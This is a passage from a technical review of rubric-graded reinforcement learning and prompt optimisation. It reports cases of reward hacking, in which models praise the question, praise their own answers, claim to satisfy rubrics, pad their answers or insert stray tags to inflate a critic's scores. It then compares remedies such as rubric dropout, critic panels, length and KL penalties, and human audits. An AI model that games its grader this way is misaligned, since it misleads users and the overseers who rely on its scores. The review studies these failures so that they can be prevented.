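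In six of the ten set-ups, even the best of twelve rounds of rewriting did not improve on the original prompt, which asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The largest gain in correlation was from 0.274 to 0.305, in a set-up where each quality had its own prompt. When Darshan and Divekar combined the best instructions for each quality in a single prompt, the correlation was 0.220, compared with 0.284 for the original combined prompt. Instructions that work separately can apparently interfere with one another, which is a concern for any critic that checks a whole rubric at once. Rewriting produced larger gains in their tests with the stronger DeepSeek v4 models.

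### Checks that can overrule the critic

Wahi concludes that a critic should advise and that fixed checks should have the final say. In the resulting system, one model explains why cases failed, another drafts changes to the prompt, and a third reviews the draft. None of the three can run tests or change the prompt. A coordinating agent does both, and it rejects a draft before the review if the draft

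- adds more than one example;
- makes more than two changes to the instructions, or five when the prompt needs restructuring;
- tells the revised model to open files, search or run commands;
- breaks the prompt's structure or changes the required output format.

The reviewing model can't reverse such a rejection. If a draft passes both stages, the coordinating agent applies it, reruns the tests and keeps the change only if the pass rate has not fallen.

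The mechanical checks use almost no compute. In a run with 100 test cases, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million, so it makes sense to reject faulty drafts before testing them. The check on the output format would also have stopped the edit that crashed the scoring program.

Over about fifty rounds, the system recorded thirteen rejections or reversals. Six changes had lowered the pass rate, three added instructions for the agent to use tools, and two added too many examples. The other two were the empty rubric and a run that passed an impossible test case. The paper counts all thirteen as bad changes averted, which overstates the benefit. The two drafts with too many examples seem to have followed the drafting model's instructions, which allowed three examples where the check allowed one. The paper also reports that a person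 caught the empty rubric.

All six changes that lowered the pass rate had passed both the mechanical checks and the model's review. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The harm appeared only in the rerun, so measuring results caught more problems than reading the drafts did.

But a rerun is only as reliable as its grading. When the critic grades the agent's free-form work, a fixed rule makes the final decision, but it uses a number from the critic. The vocabulary trick would probably pass all the mechanical checks and raise the pass rate in the rerun. The system relies on the reviewing model to detect such tricks, and Wahi concedes that this model reads text written to persuade it. The drafting model gets up to three attempts and retains earlier objections, so a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be better at satisfying the reviewer.

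The system also includes test cases that no honest answer can pass. The idea came from a case that accidentally required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. A perfect score on a suite with such a case triggers an investigation. The check can reveal leaked answers even if nobody knows how they leaked, but not a prompt that exploits the critic on ordinary cases.

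Wahi did not run the same loops without these checks, so the account can't show how much the checks improve the final prompts.

### The one suite with a useful held-out set

Developers can check whether a prompt is overfitted to its test cases by holding out some cases and not using them to guide edits. Most of these suites were too small for this check. Those with fewer than 20 cases had no held-out set, and the rest usually had four to eight held-out cases, so a single case could change the result by 12 to 25 percentage points.

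The exception was the suite of 100 contracts, which had 81 tuning cases and 19 held-out cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence, and makes no claim about generalisation for any other suite.

The similarity is less striking when the gains are counted in cases, since the loop gained nine tuning cases and two held-out ones. Rerunning an unchanged suite could shift the result by one case, and a shift of one held-out case either way would have made the held-out gain 5.3 or 15.8 points.

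The critic also graded both sets, so a prompt that exploited one of its biases would raise both pass rates. Held-out cases can show that a gain carries over to new documents, but not that quality improved.

### Flattery and self-praise in training

Model developers have reported similar tricks in loops that change a model's weights. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, mainly on writing and conversation. Early in training, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in answers with suspiciously high rewards and chose to target two of them, opening with praise for the user's question and praising the answer itself.

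Huang and colleagues then added a check to all later stages of training. An answer scores zero if it praises the question in its first sentence or contains self-praise anywhere, such as "This is a high-quality response". They report that this prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training pointless, and allowed longer runs.

The paper doesn't report how often the tricks occurred or compare the same run with and without the check. The finished model scored an average of 5.2 points higher than the original on seven tests of writing, emotional understanding and instruction following, but the check was only one part of the training method. The check gives no credit to a helpful answer that begins with "This is a great question", but it misses a compliment placed in the second sentence. The paper calls the check a deterministic filter, but the published version is a prompt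 that tells a language model which steps to follow, so it can make mistakes that a simple program would not.

The problem appeared surprisingly quickly compared with the controlled experiments with planted biases, where a smaller model took more than 450 steps to learn to exploit its critic's preference for self-praise. Self-praise may have been more common in the Ant Group model's answers from the start, or its critics may have rewarded it more.

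Mahmoud and colleagues cite another case from 2025, in which models trained at Meta produced artefacts and wordy evaluations of their own answers that led the critic to score them too highly. The developers proposed adding rubric criteria that penalise such content. This is milder than a score of zero, and it works only if the penalty is larger than the false credit. On the burn rubric, suppose self-praise leads the critic to give credit for two missing items worth 3 and 2 points. A new criterion that deducts 4 points for self-praise would still leave the answer 1 point ahead.

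*OPD Before RL* (2026) measures a related behaviour in a model trained first on example answers and then against a rubric critic. During the second stage, the model's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had requested. After 600 steps, all eight answers received full credit on 41.2% of prompts. The rubric score could no longer guide training on those prompts, although a length penalty might still separate the answers. Some of the answers presumably deserved full credit, so 41.2% is not the rate of reward hacking.

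To find out how much the claims had affected the scores, the researchers searched the answers for phrases typical of such claims and had Qwen3-32B grade the matching answers again. They instructed it to give no credit for a claim alone and to quote the part of the answer that supported each score. A program can check whether the quoted words appear in the answer, but the critic still judges whether they satisfy the criterion. The phrase search can also miss claims in unusual wording.

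### Looking for rare tricks

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses specification gaming (meeting the wording of a goal but not its purpose), cheating and overreach.

Even rare attempts to game the grading can matter, because training involves so many answers. If one answer in 10,000 contains a trick, a person who reads 200 of them has a 2% chance of seeing it. One pass through 20,000 prompts with 16 answers each would produce about 32 of these answers, and training would reinforce any that scored well.

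Developers can look for such attempts in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but this reasoning could become less reliable as evidence if the critic grades it along with the answer. If the critic penalised every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but still take them. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would then wrongly conclude that the model was taking fewer.

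## Trials of remedies

The production accounts include no comparison runs without their safeguards, but other researchers have compared runs with and without a remedy. A remedy can raise the revised model's peak quality, or it can slow the decline that follows. Slowing the decline is less useful, because a developer who regularly checks the model with a reference judge can keep the version from the peak. It still helps a developer who can't tell where the peak is.

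### Training on a random part of the rubric

A rubric's criteria normally stay the same throughout training, and generic ones such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts. A model can therefore earn the same credit at every step by learning to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary. Yang and colleagues proposed Rubric Dropout in August 2026 to make such credit unreliable.

They first measured the problem by training Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the critic. The rubrics averaged about 30 criteria for medicine and about 27 for science. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each model's answers on separate tests: HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA (questions about research) for science.

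With the 8B medical model, both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the critic's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The fall was steeper in science, where the reference score dropped from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

At every training step, Rubric Dropout randomly leaves out 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the score from those that remain. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same subset. Otherwise, two identical answers to the burn question could get different scores if one were scored only on cool water and the other only on the dressing. The critic still grades against the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

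The mathematics explains why this might work. Let w be a criterion's weight and δ the difference between an answer's verdict on it (1 or 0) and the group's average verdict. An answer's full lead over its group is the sum of w·δ. If dropout removes each criterion with probability f, then

average lead = (1 − f) × full lead

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of w²δ²

Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points. One gains all 4 from a trick that satisfies a single criterion, and the other gains 1 point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the trick earns 4 points in half of the steps and nothing in the rest, while the broader lead stays between 1 and 3 points 88% of the time. Dropout therefore reduces the average reward for a trick by the same proportion as other rewards and only makes it vary more between steps. Yang and colleagues offer this as an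 intuition, not an established mechanism, and the formulas leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

The table gives the reference scores in per cent. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Field and model size | Peak: no dropout | Peak: 30% | Peak: 50% | Late: no dropout | Late: 30% | Late: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
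| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 28.0 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 62.6 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline. In science, it raised the 8B model's late score by 7 points, but using the ordinary model as it was at its peak would have raised the score by 17. The peaks barely moved in medicine and rose by 2 to 3 points in two of the three science models. Those gains could be luck, since each peak is the highest of about thirty evaluations.

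Chance also affects the late scores. Only one setting in the table was run twice, the 4B medical model at 50% dropout. It scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. A difference as large as the one between these two runs could account for any of the medical gains, but the largest science gains are about twice as big.

Other evidence suggests that the science gain is real. By step 600, the critic accepted 88% to 90% of criteria for the 8B science models with and without dropout, but the reference judge confirmed 46.0% of all criteria without dropout and 53.4% with 50% dropout. The share confirmed rose most on criteria that required a comparison, from 41.9% to 55.9%. Late in training, the answers of the model without dropout consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all its science answers reached the length limit. When Yang and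 colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data, the model with dropout stayed ahead.

In medicine, a criterion dropout rate of 60% scored slightly lower than no dropout (27.7 against 28.2), perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Rates of 20% to 50% scored between 28.5 and 30.1, too close together to identify the best rate from single runs.

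### Near-duplicates and reweighting

Dropping one criterion has little effect if another covers the same requirement. One medical rubric, on an elbow injury in small children, had three criteria about the injury becoming rare after age 5. Dropping each criterion independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit, so it removes the requirement half the time.

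Criteria often seem to overlap. On a sample of science answers, independently dropping half the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in reward, and Yang and colleagues estimate that dropping blocks of criteria would remove about 30%.

Block Dropout had higher late scores than independent dropout for all three model sizes in both fields, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest lead was for the 4B medical model, which had two runs of each method. The paper's comparison uses the later pair, in which Block Dropout scored 25.9 and independent dropout 23.1. In the earlier pair, independent dropout led 26.2 to 25.1, and averaging both pairs reduces Block Dropout's lead to about 0.9 points.

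A method called POW3R gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, instead of dropping criteria at random. In the 8B medical run, its late score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training, although its peak was almost the same. Yang and colleagues suspect that the criteria with mixed verdicts are often the ones the model is learning to game, so extra weight speeds up the hacking. That is plausible, but they ran a simplified version of POW3R only once, and the 1.2-point deficit is smaller than the difference between the two repeat runs.

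### Telling excellent answers apart

Another approach is to improve the rubric where its mistakes do the most harm. Zhang and colleagues, whose *Chasing the Tail* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, start from the known solution to training with a KL penalty:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score ÷ β)

β is the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. If the starting model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top-scoring tenth of answers makes up 15% of what the trained model writes when β = 1, and 63% when β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the critic's errors on those answers therefore matter far more than its errors elsewhere.

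Suppose a critic ranks the best 40% of answers in reverse order and everything else correctly. Under very strong optimisation, the model ends up producing the answers the critic ranks first, which are better than only 60% of what the starting model wrote. If the critic instead reverses the worst 60% and ranks the best 40% correctly, the model still ends up producing the best answers. The theory assumes that equally good answers get equal scores, so it doesn't cover a critic that gives the longer of two equally good answers a higher score.

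To help a rubric distinguish between excellent answers, Zhang and colleagues collect answers from strong models, score them with the current rubric and take the two highest. They then prompt GPT-4.1 to identify how the two differ and to add or refine criteria accordingly. In one medical case, two excellent answers about a patient with serious symptoms had received the same score. The new criterion required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did. Repeating these steps keeps the comparison focused on the best answers.

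They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GPT-4.1-mini as the critic and compared several kinds of refinement. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "excellent" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The varied set had 16 answers per prompt from a range of strong models. GPT-4.1 judged how often the trained model beat Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. The last column shows how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two fairly good answers was better, counting ties as wrong. All figures are percentages.

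| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Win rate, finance | Correct ranking of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| One good pair | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 42.2 |
| One excellent pair | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| Four excellent pairs | 31.4 | 33.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Four excellent, varied pairs | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 47.9 |

In longer health and finance runs, models trained on unrefined rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained on the most refined rubrics scored higher and kept their high scores much longer, but they still showed over-optimisation late in training. Refinement therefore seems to help more than dropout, which left the peaks almost unchanged.

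However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the result. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that differences between the rubric writer's preferences and the judge's could not confound the comparison. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences. The 5-point gain on HealthBench is better evidence because physicians wrote its criteria, though those criteria also mostly reward added content.

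### Criteria that count only together

Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes ProRubric, which sorts a rubric into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. On the burn rubric, an answer that recommended butter would get no credit for recommending cool water if both items belonged to a group on immediate treatment.

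The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the critic in training, graded both.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
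| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not reworded | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

With the weighted sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" in 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric model met both in 5,300 characters. But asking the critic for one overall score, without regrouping, did just as well on average.

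None of these methods prevented a loss of appropriateness. In a repeat of the training, the appropriateness score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps under the weighted sum. With ProRubric it was still 50.3 at that point but ended at 35.3. ProRubric therefore slowed and reduced the decline, but the untrained model still scored highest on this measure, so stopping at the peak score would have meant keeping the untrained model.

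Reinforcement learning from a rubric isn't always the best use of the data. A model trained on example answers from the same data, without a critic, scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric for coverage. But this training lowered accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left it unchanged.

### Panels of critics

Using several critics may help, because a trick that fools one may not fool another. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this in training in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical rubrics with each of five critics, and its HealthBench score rose from 25.7% to between 29.6% and 33.9%, depending on the critic.

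Simply averaging two critics' ratings was less effective than using the better critic alone. Training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 29.6%, with DeepSeek-V3.1 to 33.8%, and with their average to 30.7%. The researchers then excluded the roughly 5% of answers on which the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, giving them the group's average reward so that GRPO neither encouraged nor discouraged them. The score rose to 34.7%.

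The best version, with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, also gave more weight to the more confident critic. It calculated the average and variance of each critic's rating from the probabilities the critic assigned to ratings 1 to 5, then weighted each average by 1 ÷ (1 + variance). If one critic is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between 2 and 5, the second critic's average is 3.5 with a variance of 2.25. Its weight is 0.31, compared with 1 for the first critic, so the combined rating is 3.88 instead of the unweighted 3.75. This version scored 36.4% with the exclusion rule and 33.0% without it.

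The panel's 2.5-point gain over the best single critic is uncertain. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, excluding disagreements above 30% of the scale raised the score from 31.4% to 33.0%, but thresholds of 25% and 35% lowered it to 30.1% and 27.3%. These changes look more like differences between single runs than evidence of a real optimum, and the researchers chose the threshold on part of the test they then reported. On GPQA-Diamond, where they trained every version five times, the panel's lead of 41.2% to 40.6% was not statistically significant. Excluding disagreements can also discard cases in which one critic correctly flags a danger that the other misses.

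*QUBRIC* (2026) found that three quite different critics produced models of comparable quality: a 32-billion-parameter model, a 235-billion-parameter model and a commercial Claude Sonnet model. If that is typical, combining critics would add little.

Shared errors limit any panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

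effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on two other datasets the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* likewise found no clear advantage for a panel's median rating over the best single judge on any of seven sets of rubric grades.

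These comparisons put panels at a disadvantage because they pick the best judge after the answers are known, which a developer without human labels can't do. They also used fixed texts, and a panel might be more useful in training, where the model has to find tricks that work on every critic. The experiment with two critics is too noisy to confirm this.

### Limits on length

A length penalty addresses padding. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues added one to training with GPT-4o-mini, the average answer shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and the HealthBench score rose from 29.6% to 31.4%. Part of that rise may have come from fewer answers being cut off, because the test truncated them at about 4,000 characters. Truncation can affect scores a lot. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.2% on the full test with a generous length limit, but 20.8% on the 1,000-prompt test, where 97%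 of its answers reached the 4,000-character limit.

In mathematics, *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a length penalty improved the best validation accuracy by 4.7%. This is one of the few trials in which a remedy clearly raised peak accuracy on problems with known answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that answers grew without limit when the researchers removed the length penalty from their method.

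Penalising long reasoning can also suppress useful reasoning. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model on tasks that require careful use of supplied documents. Rubric training raised its test score from 22.8 to 24.6. With a penalty on reasoning beyond 8,000 tokens, the score was 20.9, lower than before rubric training. The average length of reasoning fell to about 4,000 tokens, half the point at which the penalty started, so the model had apparently become brief even where the penalty didn't apply.

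Shorter answers may also keep the same faults. In the ProRubric study, halving the length limit shortened answers by 42% but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points, less than the variation between runs.

### Staying close to the starting model

In the ProRubric study, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 restored appropriateness, but only because the model learned almost nothing and scored close to the untrained version on both measures. When Goel and colleagues kept the KL penalty in their training on research plans, some qualities of the plans, such as detail and specificity, got worse late in training, which did not happen without the penalty.

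The KL penalty worked better in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where the critic was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that graded school maths and had the correct answers. Without a safeguard, the model in training learned to get undeserved high scores by adding extra brackets and invented web tags. Its true accuracy peaked early while the critic's score rose sharply. The KL penalty and gradient regularisation each prevented the worst of this, but accuracy ended higher with gradient regularisation, which steers training away from solutions where small changes to the weights alter the reward sharply.

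Crude tricks like these take a model far from its normal writing, so they incur a large penalty. Padding and stock disclaimers require a much smaller change and may incur only a small one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects more generally that the penalty limits the damage from a flawed score but "does not repair the proxy itself".

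### Checks against facts

A reward based on outside evidence is harder to game than a critic's score, but the model can still exploit whatever the reward leaves out. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained models to avoid false statements by checking their answers against documents retrieved from a search. The reward was all or nothing, so an answer with even one contradicted claim earned none. With a very weak KL penalty, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, which contain few errors because they make few claims. When the reward was instead the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the model added true but less relevant statements. Both behaviours lowered its results on AlpacaEval. A factual check therefore needs a second measure of whether the answer is useful.

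The same holds for programs that check part of a task. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the true score rose with a complete check and fell with every partial check.

### Auditing credited criteria by hand

No published trial seems to have compared the same training loop with and without regular human audits. But the statistics of audits are well understood and can be used to calculate what a small audit can detect.

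Suppose a developer draws 200 criteria at random from all those the critic has just credited, and an expert finds that 30 of them, or 15%, are false credits. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) = 0.049

or about 5 points, so the true share is probably between 10% and 20%. If the critic credited 80% of all criteria, about 12 points of that 80% are undeserved. At three minutes per criterion, the audit takes ten hours. Halving the margin would take 800 criteria and forty hours.

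The criteria should come from 200 different answers. If the expert instead checks 20 criteria in each of ten answers, and errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 verdicts count as only about 69 independent ones under the formula for effective votes, and the margin of error grows to more than 8 points.

Repeating the audit later in training can reveal a trend only if it is fairly large. If false credit rises from 15% to 25%, two audits of 200 criteria each will detect a significant difference about 70% of the time. They would detect a rise to 20% only about a quarter of the time.

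This audit finds false credits but misses credits the critic wrongly withheld. To correct the score for both errors, the developer needs a sample of criteria that people marked as met and another of criteria they marked as not met. If a critic with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 70% of criteria, the corrected pass rate is 67%, with a margin of error of about 8 points when each sample has 100 criteria. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows how to narrow that margin without more labels. The developer first labels about ten criteria of each kind, estimates which kind contributes more uncertainty, and uses most of the remaining labels on that kind.

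An expert who audits only the criteria can't find faults that the rubric doesn't cover. To find those, the expert also has to compare some whole answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric.

### The remedies compared

The table includes remedies from the earlier experiments. Differences in scores are in percentage points.

| Remedy | Fault addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
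| Keeping the version from the peak | Over-optimisation | Worth 17 points over the late average in one science run | Regular grading by a reference judge |
| Self-internalisation gap | Training for too long | Chose versions within 0.13% of the panel's peak score | Extra calculations, no judge |
| Stronger critic | False credit | Higher peak and nearly twice the final gain on HealthBench | More computing time per grade |
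| Critic that reasons first | False credit | Higher reference scores, but the answers also misled the reference judge | As many machines as training itself |
| Rubric Dropout | Tricks that earn credit at every step | Slower decline, by 0 to 7 points; peaks mostly unchanged | Almost none |
| Block Dropout | Near-duplicate criteria | A further 1 to 2 points in most comparisons, nearly all from single runs | Grouping the criteria once |
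| Refining with excellent answers | Ties and errors among the best answers | Higher scores and a later decline; one model wrote the rubrics and judged | Several strong answers and comparisons per prompt |
| Rubric repair | Gaps in the rubric | Best in 13 of 15 training comparisons, judged by a model | Several rounds of attack and repair per prompt |
| Updated rubrics | Criteria that no longer separate answers | Gains of about 2 points in two studies | Rubric writing throughout training |
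| Grouped criteria or one overall score | Easy criteria that offset a vital one | Recovered over a third of the lost appropriateness | Regrouping once, or none for an overall score |
| Panel of critics | Errors the critics don't share | No gain from averaging; uncertain gain from excluding disagreements | One grading per critic |
| Length penalty | Padding | Raised the peak in maths; did harm in a task that needed long reasoning | Almost none, but may suppress useful work |
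| KL penalty | Tricks far from normal writing | Worked with a very small critic; stopped learning in the ProRubric study | Slower learning |
| Check against facts or by a program | Errors with a definite answer | Reliable if complete; models exploited partial checks | Building the check |
| Mechanical checks on prompt edits | Faulty or overfitted edits | No comparison run | Almost none |
| Human audit | False credit that models share | No comparison run; 200 verdicts give a margin of about 5 points | About ten hours per audit |
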